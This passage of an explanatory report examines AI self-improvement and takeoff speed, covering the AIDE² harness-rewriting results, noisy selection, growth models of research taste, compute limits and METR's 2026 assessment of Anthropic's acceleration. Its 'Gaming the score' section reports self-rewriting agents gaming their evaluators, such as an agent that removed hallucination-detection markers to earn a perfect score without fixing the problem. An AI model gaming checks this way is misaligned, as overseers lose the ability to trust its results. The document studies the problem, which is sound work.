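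Not every surviving change was useful. A new rule against choosing solutions that scored well by luck never altered which solution the agent chose on the later benchmarks. It may have survived because the same rewrite included a helpful change, just as a neutral mutation can spread alongside a beneficial one.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in selection. Higher scores are better.

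| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 rewrites | After 85 rewrites | Human-tuned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Data-science contests (MLE-Bench) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| Research code (FML-Bench) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (WeatherBench 2) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent from AIDE² clearly beat the human-tuned agent on programming contests, but the human-tuned agent did no better on them than the agent AIDE² started from. The final and human-tuned agents did equally well on research code, and the final agent's lead on data-science contests was about as large as its margin of error. Its lead in weather forecasting was large, but that result comes from three runs of a single task, and the human-tuned agent's results varied widely.

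The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) described the result as beating two years of hand-tuning in a hundredth of the time. But the run depended on those two years, because the human-tuned agent proposed all 99 rewrites.

A better harness can matter as much as a better model. On the programming contests, with a larger budget, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. On the data-science contests the harness mattered less, and Fable 5 did about equally well with either.

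### Whether later rounds were more productive

AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first 50 steps and two in the remaining steps. On three of the four outside benchmarks, the last 38 rewrites made no clear difference. A slowdown is normal in any search. The outer agent never changed, so the run could not show whether an improved agent is better at making improvements.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately, in what they call an ignition test. They had two outer agents try to improve the agent from step 47: the step-47 agent itself and the human-tuned agent. Each had three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were almost identical, 0.780 for the step-47 agent and 0.782 for the human-tuned one. The step-47 agent came close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-tuned one, but they consider three runs each too few to conclude anything.

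If that faster start is real, the new agent improves things twice as fast and then stops at the same level. A twofold gain in speed, repeated over further generations, could make progress accelerate, but only if each new improver also beat the last. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026) describes the scale Weco uses to separate these achievements. At Level 1, which is all Weco claims, self-improvement is a better use of resources than human research. At Level 2, the improved agent is a better improver, and at Level 3, progress keeps speeding up on a fixed budget.

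In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Tang, 2026), a language model proposes ways to divide a task among copies of itself, judges the results, and then trains on the best records, so the model changes as well as the harness. After two cycles, its performance for a given amount of output was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four open-ended benchmarks. Two cycles are too few to show whether the gains grow.

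*SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports that an automated search found four changes to a coding agent's harness that cut its running cost by about a third and left its performance about the same. The same budget then pays for about 1.5 times as many runs, but the proposals are no better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that some systems have improved how they produce updates in limited settings, but that none has demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

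### The best of many noisy scores

A loop that keeps whatever scores highest will appear to progress even if its changes do nothing. Suppose 100 agents are equally good and their grades differ only by luck. The second grade has a one in two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one in three chance, and so on. On average, the 100 grades will include about 4.2 new records after the first. AIDE²'s three complete runs accepted seven, two and four rewrites, an average of 4.3, so the number of accepted rewrites is no evidence of real improvement. The outside benchmarks provide much better evidence, because a lucky grade would not carry over to new tasks.

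Even when candidates differ in quality, the winner's score overstates its lead. Suppose 100 rewritten agents differ in true ability with a standard deviation of one point, and luck adds an error with the same standard deviation to each score.

- The variances add up, so measured scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.4 points.
- The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which is a lead of 3.5 points.
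- Ability and luck contribute equally to the variance, so on average each supplies half of the winner's lead, or about 1.8 points.
- A new test keeps the ability and draws the luck afresh, so the expected lead falls to 1.8 points.

In general, the share of the lead that is real equals the variance in ability divided by the total variance in scores. Testing 10,000 agents instead of 100 would raise the measured lead to 5.4 points, but still only half of it would be real. Averaging four independent tests of each agent cuts the variance from luck to a quarter, so 80 percent of the lead is real.

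The Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent solved 38.0 percent of the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7 percent of the full benchmark, so its gain over the starting agent shrank from 24 points to 16.5. A score based on 50 tasks has a margin of error of about 7 points, so luck can affect it considerably.

Luck can also distort the rest of the search, as it can in autoresearch. AIDE² rejected several rewrites whose scores fell short by only 0.004 to 0.007, less than the usual variation between runs, so some of them may have been real improvements.

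### Gaming the score

Agents that rewrite themselves can also exploit flaws in their evaluators. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce the language model's tendency to make up results from tools it had never run. One agent partly fixed the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect the problem, without fixing it. Selection by score alone would have favored the second agent. The agents could not see the detection code here, and such gaming was more common when they could.

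In AIDE², the research agent sees only a public score, which guides its search, while the outer loop decides which rewrites to keep using a private grade from data the research agent never sees. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best on the public score, so the private grade made a large difference. However, the outer agent reads earlier private grades when proposing the next rewrite and could gradually adapt to them, so the outside benchmarks were necessary.

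Srikanth and colleagues also measured gaming on a type of task the loop had never used, speeding up small programs for graphics processors. They counted a case as gaming if the program ran faster in isolation but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in a real training run. The rate fell from 55 percent of 38 cases for the starting agent to 32 percent for the final one, compared with 39 percent for the human-tuned agent. This definition also includes genuine optimizations that fail to carry over. Still, the selection process did not directly reward the decline.

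The final agent also patched a faulty scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues describe this as repairing the evaluation instead of exploiting it, though an agent that can repair its evaluator may also be able to weaken it. The repair was legitimate, but it would also have raised the agent's grade, so part of the rise to 0.778 may not reflect better research.

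Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, says the failures it has seen include "self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment". A private test catches such changes only if it resembles how the system will be used.

### The "Goodhart singularity"

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that this would prevent an AI system isolated in a data centre from quickly improving itself to superhuman ability in every field.

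- AI systems become good at most tasks only by practising them.
- For most tasks, AI companies have plenty of commentary but few records of people doing the task. An AI system that learns faster from data gains nothing where there is no data.
- Simulations can't fill the gap. An isolated system can't check them against the world, and some information, such as which product customers will prefer, doesn't exist until customers choose.
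- The system would therefore improve on benchmarks much more than in the world.

Reed says that the claim about missing data is partly a guess, and makes an exception for coding, where the program's text is itself the product. But Reed notes that even in coding, software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. If this applied equally to the Darwin Gödel Machine's first and best agents, their true success rates would be about 10 and 25 percent instead of 20 and 50. The benchmark would exaggerate both rates but not the ratio between them. Reed's conclusion follows only if the gap between score and actual performance widens as the loop runs. The one direct measurement of such a gap in AIDE², the rate of gaming, went down.

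The argument doesn't apply where a check is exact. A proof assistant accepts only valid proofs, so a system that gets better at passing this test is getting better at proving theorems. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves became superhuman without outside data, because the rules determine who has won. But exact checks cover less than they seem to. A proof assistant can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving, and an AI laboratory can measure precisely how well a model predicts unseen text, but not how useful it will be to people who have yet to try it.

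Results on new tasks count against the strictest version of the claim about practice, that agents improve only at the tasks used to select them. None of the tasks AIDE² used for selection involved weather, yet both rewritten agents found nearly the same large improvement to a weather-forecasting program in all three of their runs. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. Transfer was weaker in other tests. The best Polyglot agent solved only 24.5 percent of SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 percent for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a different language model, its advantage over the starting agent on Polyglot shrank to about one percentage point.

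All of these new tasks came with a score, so they don't test Reed's main concern, which is work that nobody can score from inside a data centre. The closest evidence is the test by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents without a score gave up on promising approaches too early. That fits Reed's argument, although the agents failed at a kind of AI research, which Reed expects to be easier to automate than most work.

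A common reply is that an isolated system wouldn't need to master every field in advance if it could invent a way to learn new ones very quickly. Reed doubts that anyone could identify the best learning method without testing candidates on a varied set of real problems. But a laboratory could create a hidden test of learning ability by withholding all material about some existing fields and measuring how quickly each method learns them. The test would be less informative about fields, such as military command, that differ greatly from any with good records.

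Even if Reed is right, AI research could speed up a great deal, because much of it produces results that can be measured inside a data centre. The systems' ability in other fields would lag until they had worked in those fields.

A fixed test eventually limits progress inside the data centre too. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) explains that self-improving agents stall once they have learned everything the test can measure, and describes a method that improves the evaluator along with the agents. That could extend progress in coding, where a program can generate harder tests. Where quality depends on what voters or customers will choose, improving the evaluator requires new information from them, so the agents can improve only as fast as those people respond.

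## How direction enters models of takeoff speed

Models of takeoff use a single equation to represent both how much better AI systems get at choosing experiments and how much harder the remaining improvements get to find.

### A growth equation that includes taste

Most models of takeoff speed start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, in which the yearly gain in software efficiency, S, equals research effort multiplied by S^(1−β). When S doubles, a laboratory can train an equally capable AI model with half as much compute. The parameter β measures how much harder further improvements become as S rises, which is called the fishing-out effect. If β is 1, each doubling of S halves its growth rate unless research effort doubles as well.

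The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets research effort equal to research taste multiplied by throughput. Direction enters the model through taste. If a system's proposals succeed twice as often and each success is worth as much as before, its taste has doubled.

- Dividing the yearly gain by S gives the growth rate, which is taste × throughput × S^(−β).
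- Taste doubles *m* times for each doubling of effective compute. If training compute is fixed, effective compute rises only with S, so taste is proportional to S^m.
- If throughput is fixed too, the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β).

If *m* is greater than β, better taste alone makes the growth rate rise as software improves. The model's developers call this a taste-only singularity. If *m* equals β, growth is exponential, and if *m* is smaller, growth slows. In economists' models of research as random draws, *m* is zero. It is also zero for a proposer that does ten times better than random but never improves.

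### A worked example

Suppose β is 1, throughput is fixed, and efficiency starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 100 percent a year. These numbers keep the arithmetic simple and are not a forecast.

| Taste growth (*m*) | First doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 512 years | 999 years |
| 0.5 | 10 months | 19 years | 61 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 6.9 years |
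| 1.2 | 8 months | 2 months | 3.7 years |

When *m* is 0, efficiency rises by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. When *m* is 1.2, the equation predicts infinite efficiency after five years, so it must stop being accurate before then.

A fixed tenfold advantage only divides every time by ten, so it cuts the 999 years in the first row to 100. That is still far longer than a proposer with no initial advantage takes if its *m* is 1. The proposer with the fixed advantage is ahead at first, but the other catches up after about 3.6 years, when each has made software 37 times as efficient.

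A fixed advantage in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. In the first row of the table, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate at first, but after ten years efficiency would be growing by 9.5 percent a year, compared with 9.1 percent without the doubling, because the faster search has used up more of the easy improvements. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, an earlier forecast by the AI Futures Project, implicitly assumed that permanently doubling research effort would permanently double the growth rate. The group corrected this and lowered its estimates of how much early AI systems help, and together these changes moved its forecast for the automation of coding about two years later.

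Even a constant factor can matter a great deal. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year. Safety researchers and governments would have little time to respond, even though the shape of the curve would be the same.

A blind loop can also speed up if its throughput grows. With *m* at 0 and throughput doubling every year, the thousandfold gain takes 9.4 years instead of 999. If throughput grows fivefold every year, the growth rate rises from 100 percent to about 160 percent a year and then levels off. For acceleration to continue, throughput has to grow at an increasing rate. This could happen if better software reduced the compute each experiment needs, or if better AI earned more money to spend on chips. If throughput is proportional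 to S^q, progress accelerates whenever *m* + *q* is greater than β, so a large enough *q* produces acceleration even without direction.

### Where the numbers for taste come from

No one has measured *m* directly. The 2026 tests of research taste track how it improves over time rather than with each doubling of effective compute. The AI Futures Model instead combines two estimates.

The first is how much taste varies among people. The model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much progress from each experiment as the median researcher, and that each standard deviation of skill multiplies progress by the same amount, about 1.5. The second is how quickly AI systems move up this scale. The developers based this on how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on various other measures.

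A survey of 12 people gives some support to the assumption that each standard deviation has the same effect. The developers used the answers to compare the gain per standard deviation among the best researchers with the gain per standard deviation across the whole upper half. A ratio of 1 would fit the assumption exactly, and the median ratio was 1.01 or 0.95, depending on the assumed number of researchers. The developers warned against putting much weight on such a small survey.

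The survey also does not cover skill beyond the human range, where the assumption matters most. If it held there, a system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as well as the median researcher. One critic of the model had no idea whether that was true. The model includes an upper limit on taste, but the limit has little effect near the human range.

Eli Lifland, one of the developers, chose settings whose median values imply a β of about 0.32 and an *m* of about 0.25. At these values, taste grows too slowly for a taste-only singularity, and each doubling of taste takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. But Lifland was very unsure of the inputs and ran the model many times with different values. Successive doublings got faster in 38 percent of the runs. That figure reflects one forecaster's uncertainty and is not a measured frequency.

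Missing the threshold by so little would make little difference over a thousandfold gain in efficiency, even though growth eventually fades below the threshold and explodes above it. If efficiency again starts out growing by 100 percent a year, that gain takes 8.8 years at Lifland's median values, 6.9 years exactly at the threshold, and 5.5 years if *m* exceeds β by the same small margin.

In the median run, AI takes about five years to get from fully automating coding to superintelligence, partly because the model also includes growing compute. Lifland's own estimate is about two years. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which Lifland expects to speed up takeoff.

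Critics have also questioned the model's assumption that taste depends on effective compute. If taste instead comes from experience with experiments, a shortage of compute for them would slow the growth of taste as well as throughput. Another criticism implies that progress could be faster than the model predicts. The model sets a company's taste equal to the average among its remaining researchers, human and AI, but the best people often decide what everyone else works on, so a few AI systems with excellent taste could have more influence than the average suggests.

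### More researchers instead of better ones

Progress could also accelerate without any improvement in taste if more efficient software let the same chips run more AI researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025) use a model of this kind in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They conclude that once AI could do all the work of AI research, progress would probably accelerate, and the first such systems might create far more advanced ones within months on the same hardware.

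Their model depends on *r*, the returns to software research. If doubling research input doubles software efficiency once, *r* is 1, and if it doubles efficiency twice, *r* is 2. When AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers the chips can run, so if *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the last.

Suppose that research effort in the growth equation is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so λ has the same role as *m* has for taste, and Eth and Davidson's *r* equals λ/β. Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the power of S in the yearly gain, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of *r* pass 1 when λ passes β, but they otherwise differ. With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.25, Eth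 and Davidson's *r* is 2 and Ord's is 1.25.

Ord calls this process a labour explosion, because it multiplies AI researchers without making any of them smarter. He treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of human researchers has grown. They find that software has probably improved faster, which puts *r* above 1. But estimates of software progress vary widely. Some studies find that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, improves between 1.5-fold and threefold a year, while one estimate for the whole training process is tenfold. If research input triples every year, these figures put *r* between 0.4 and 2.1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion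 debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to such weak evidence, and argue that all the empirical work so far has used flawed data and models.

### Measuring the whole loop at once

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to separate taste from coding speed. It multiplies three quantities and measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

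- The first is the return to research, much like Eth and Davidson's *r*. They set it at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
- The second is how much a one-point rise in the index increases research effort. Hardly any data exist on this.
- The third is how much better software raises the index. They estimate that a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

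If the product is above 1, AI progress accelerates even when the number of people and chips stays the same. With their values for the first and third quantities, this requires each point on the index to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 rises of 15 percent roughly double research effort, as needed to offset the greater difficulty of the next doubling.

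Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when the evidence did not clearly show that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain in their own productivity, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but they also believe the gain per point has been rising, so past data may understate what the next models will contribute.

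The conclusion is sensitive to the first quantity. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But compute spent on AI systems that help with research has recently grown very quickly, and if research inputs are growing more than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

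A single figure for the whole loop also doesn't show where AI's proposals are good. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that part's compute to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call such a limited gain a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in optimising how a model runs, and to help less with new architectures. A loop could therefore pass the test for acceleration for a while, then stall once the parts AI can't improve use most of the compute.

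### How long each generation takes

In the growth equation, every gain in efficiency immediately helps to produce the next. But an AI system has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can contribute. Ord shows that the time this takes, the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity in finite time, which is what a singularity means in mathematics.

In the worked example with *m* at 1.2, efficiency becomes infinite after five years. If each system instead works for exactly one year before its successor takes over, efficiency rises only 76-fold in five years, and the thousandfold gain takes seven years instead of 3.7. Growth still gets faster every year, but efficiency never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount.

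Ord proves that a singularity requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If generations last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no singularity. If the first lasts a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is only two years, and there would be a singularity even if every generation added the same amount.

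Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an agent rewriting its own harness, take only seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would soon stop producing gains. He therefore thinks it plausible that progress would speed up for a time, settle into very fast exponential growth, and then level off.

This rules out a singularity, but it may not make takeoff much slower. Suppose the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, so that infinitely many would fit into four years. The tenth doubling would end just before the four years are up. If every doubling had to take at least a month, the tenth would end only about three and a half months later.

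Better taste in choosing experiments can reduce generation time only so far, because it shortens the research before a training run but not the run itself. If a generation consists of nine months of research and three months of training, a tenfold improvement in taste cuts the total from 12 months to just under four, and perfect taste would cut it to three.

Eth and Davidson suggest getting around this limit by using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. After a fourfold gain, a laboratory could train the next model in half the time and still double its effective compute. Repeating this would make each generation shorter than the last, but each model would improve by less than it otherwise could. Testing a model and building the infrastructure to train it also take time, and more efficient training does not necessarily shorten either.

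### Whether a shortage of compute caps the gain

An experiment needs programming and chips to run on. If AI systems supplied unlimited programming, chips would limit how fast experiments could be run. The gain in speed before reaching that limit depends on how well programming can replace compute, for example by making code more efficient or learning more from each run.

The AI Futures Model describes this with a standard formula from economics, in which one parameter sets how easily labour and compute replace each other. At 0, unlimited labour would make throughput unlimited. If labour and compute are weighted equally, unlimited labour would only double throughput at −1, but would raise it nearly 90-fold at the model's median value of −0.155. Small differences in this parameter, which nobody has measured well, therefore produce very different forecasts. The model's 90 percent range for the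 effect of unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well labour and compute substitute for each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the results as inconclusive. One unknown is whether experiments have to get bigger as models do. If a useful experiment needs 1 percent of the compute of a full training run, and the largest model becomes ten times as big, a fixed budget covers only a tenth as many experiments.

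Laboratories can't gain much by moving compute from training to experiments either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10 percent. Giving up the final runs would have increased the compute for experiments by about a ninth.

Better algorithms might also need more compute to be worth using. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which algorithmic improvements help only until they reach the level of available training compute, and further improvements do nothing until the laboratory has more chips. Some evidence suggests that past algorithmic progress helped large models much more than small ones. But researchers may have found algorithms suited to large models because they were trying to build large models. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason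 to look for other kinds.

The main reply to the compute argument is that better-chosen experiments need less compute. In the AI Futures Model, taste multiplies throughput, so it raises research effort even when every chip is busy. Throughput rises less than proportionally with compute, so when compute is the only limit, doubling taste raises research effort as much as nearly tripling compute. Lifland also expects AI companies with abundant AI labour to move towards research that needs fewer experiments.

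One limit to this reply is that a hit rate can't exceed 100 percent. Karpathy's agent succeeded in just under 3 percent of its experiments, so avoiding every failure would have made it at most 35 times as productive. Any further gain would have to come from finding bigger improvements or testing them with less compute. On harder problems, the starting hit rate is lower, so there is more room for improvement. Another limit is that the value of some ideas is apparent only in large models, so testing them takes large experiments however well they are chosen.

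### Fast progress without superhuman taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, does not model research taste as a separate skill and still forecasts very rapid progress. It has eight parameters, while the AI Futures Model has 33. Kwa built it partly because the larger model was too sensitive to some of its settings. Changing the setting that controls whether progress on longer tasks speeds up could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

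In Kwa's model, people work only on the tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI has automated half the tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the rest, and at 99 percent automation, 100 times as much. AI never automates everything, so the remaining human work always limits progress. Extra labour also has strongly diminishing returns. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, 99 percent automation raises research output only about 2.6-fold if compute stays the same.

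The median forecast is still that AI will automate more than 99 percent of AI research in 2032. In most runs, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035, because compute and the number of human researchers also keep growing. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. Software efficiency then grows very quickly, but without the acceleration that improving taste could cause.

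Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and describes its inputs as educated guesses. The model is meant to forecast when AI will be able to do AI research, not how fast capability would rise afterwards. Kwa says takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if AI systems developed superhuman taste in choosing experiments. In the model, large and rapid changes don't require AI to have better taste than people, provided that compute keeps growing. If compute stopped growing, taste would matter far more.

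### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who trains language models, expects AI to become central to its own development without causing a fast takeoff. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that a fast takeoff would require a self-improvement loop that AI can run by itself and that loses no efficiency as it continues. He argues that three kinds of friction weaken the loop in practice.

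- Agents are good at optimising one number at a time, such as a model's error on a test. The best researchers get many ideas to work together without spoiling one another, which is a different skill.
- Adding more agents brings diminishing returns, because they increasingly repeat one another's work.
- People will keep control of the most expensive resources. Lambert doubts that a company would hand over billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems working alone, and expects internal politics over who gets chips to continue however good the models become.

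Each of these corresponds to a part of the growth equation. If agents improve only at narrow tasks, a gain in efficiency adds less to their taste, which lowers *m*. Repeated work lowers λ. The AI Futures Model already assumes that 100 times as many coders produce only ten times as much, so repeated work doesn't by itself rule out acceleration. Human control over chips limits throughput and could lengthen each generation, though Lambert considers this a minor effect.

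The first friction is the most serious, and the projects that failed on open-ended questions in 2026 are some evidence for it. Lambert doesn't estimate its size, though, and whether the threshold for acceleration is met depends on sizes. An *m* of 0.25 is too low if β is 0.32 but high enough if β is 0.2. Lambert also expects AI to make the industry much better at improving existing methods, but doubts that this will lead to entirely new kinds of AI. In the growth equation, β would then rise as the current approach runs out of improvements, whereas the models assume it stays constant.

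Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Whether this contradicts the other forecasts depends on the scale used to measure progress. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a tripling of software efficiency adds about seven points whatever the starting level. If efficiency tripled every year, it would grow exponentially while the index rose in a straight line. Ord gives a similar example from chess, where computers have improved roughly linearly on the usual rating scale but exponentially in their odds of beating a given opponent. A steady rise on a capability index is therefore weak evidence against exponential growth in software efficiency. Better evidence against a taste-driven takeoff would be each doubling of efficiency taking longer than the last, even as AI took over more of the research.

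## What the acceleration measured in 2026 shows

In November 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and judged that AI was probably the main cause. A laboratory's progress can double because it runs twice as many experiments or because it chooses them twice as well. The difference matters for forecasts because running more experiments requires more chips or tests that use less compute, while better choices speed up research even when every chip is already in use.

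### Telling more experiments from better ones

The hit rate per experiment and the gain per unit of compute used for experiments help to separate these causes. For example, a laboratory might run 1,000 experiments a year, use one unit of compute for each, and find 30 improvements of equal size. It could double its progress in at least three ways.

| | Experiments | Compute used | Improvements | Hit rate | Improvements per 100 units of compute |
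|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30 | 3% | 3 |
| Twice as many chips | 2,000 | 2,000 | 60 | 3% | 3 |
| Code that halves the compute per experiment | 2,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 3% | 6 |
| Better-chosen experiments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 6 |

Only better choices raise both the hit rate and the gain per unit of compute here. If researchers instead chose ideas with larger payoffs, the gain per unit of compute would rise but the hit rate might not, so it also helps to know the size of each improvement.

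Both figures tend to fall as the easy improvements run out, which can hide a gain in skill. If last year's researchers would succeed 2 percent of the time on this year's problems, a hit rate that stays at 3 percent means the choices have become 1.5 times as good. A laboratory could avoid this problem by randomly assigning each experiment slot to either its staff's choice or an AI system's, and comparing the results. It would need about 750 experiments of each kind to have a good chance of telling a 3 percent hit rate from a 6 percent one. The measurements published in 2026 mostly measure other things.

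### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models itself.

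The main public measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities. Most of the team settled on about 2, but said that 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

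METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR said this estimate was substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share. METR also thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One may be the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to these models. A single advance of that size can make scores rise faster for a while even if nobody has become better at choosing experiments.

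Benchmark scores measure what research produces, so by themselves they can't show whether a laboratory ran more experiments or better ones. METR also limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear question and a result that can be graded. Anthropic's models already score close to the maximum on many of the company's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to measure.

### Trying the ideas people used to skip

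The interviews provide more direct evidence about experiments, with two researchers describing higher throughput. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to leave some experiments undone because coding up a single idea took a day or two, and that with AI's help they now try far more ideas. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Trying more ideas can speed up progress while lowering the hit rate. A researcher might have 100 ideas, ten with a 10 percent chance each of working and 90 with a 2 percent chance each. Testing only the best ten yields one improvement on average. Testing all 100 yields 2.8, so progress nearly triples, although the hit rate falls from 10 percent to 2.8 percent. If AI mainly made it practical to test ideas that people had rightly considered less promising, Anthropic's experiments could have become less well directed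 on average in the year its progress doubled.

METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life", early hints that such contributions might come soon. This limitation restricts how much of the acceleration could have come from AI deciding what to investigate, but AI may still have helped researchers direct their work. A researcher who asks an AI system to criticise a plan before running it may choose better experiments while still making every decision.

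*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no strong diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) states the finding more narrowly, as no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Outsiders can't examine the reasons for the finding because Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks before publication.

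METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and key intermediate measures, which are the most likely places to find something close to a gain per unit of compute. Publishing it might not have settled the question, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

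### Compute for experiments

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute is what a laboratory uses to produce its main models, and excludes the compute used to test ideas beforehand. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to also give them more compute for experiments.

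Tadepalli uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. Tripling both triples progress, while tripling labour alone raises it about 1.8-fold, an increase a little over 40 percent as large. After allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 percent, rather than METR's 80 percent.

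Extra chips allow more experiments or larger ones, but they don't make the experiments better chosen. AI could still deserve the credit if Anthropic added the chips only because AI had made them more useful, but that makes little difference to the question of direction.

### Code, speed and value

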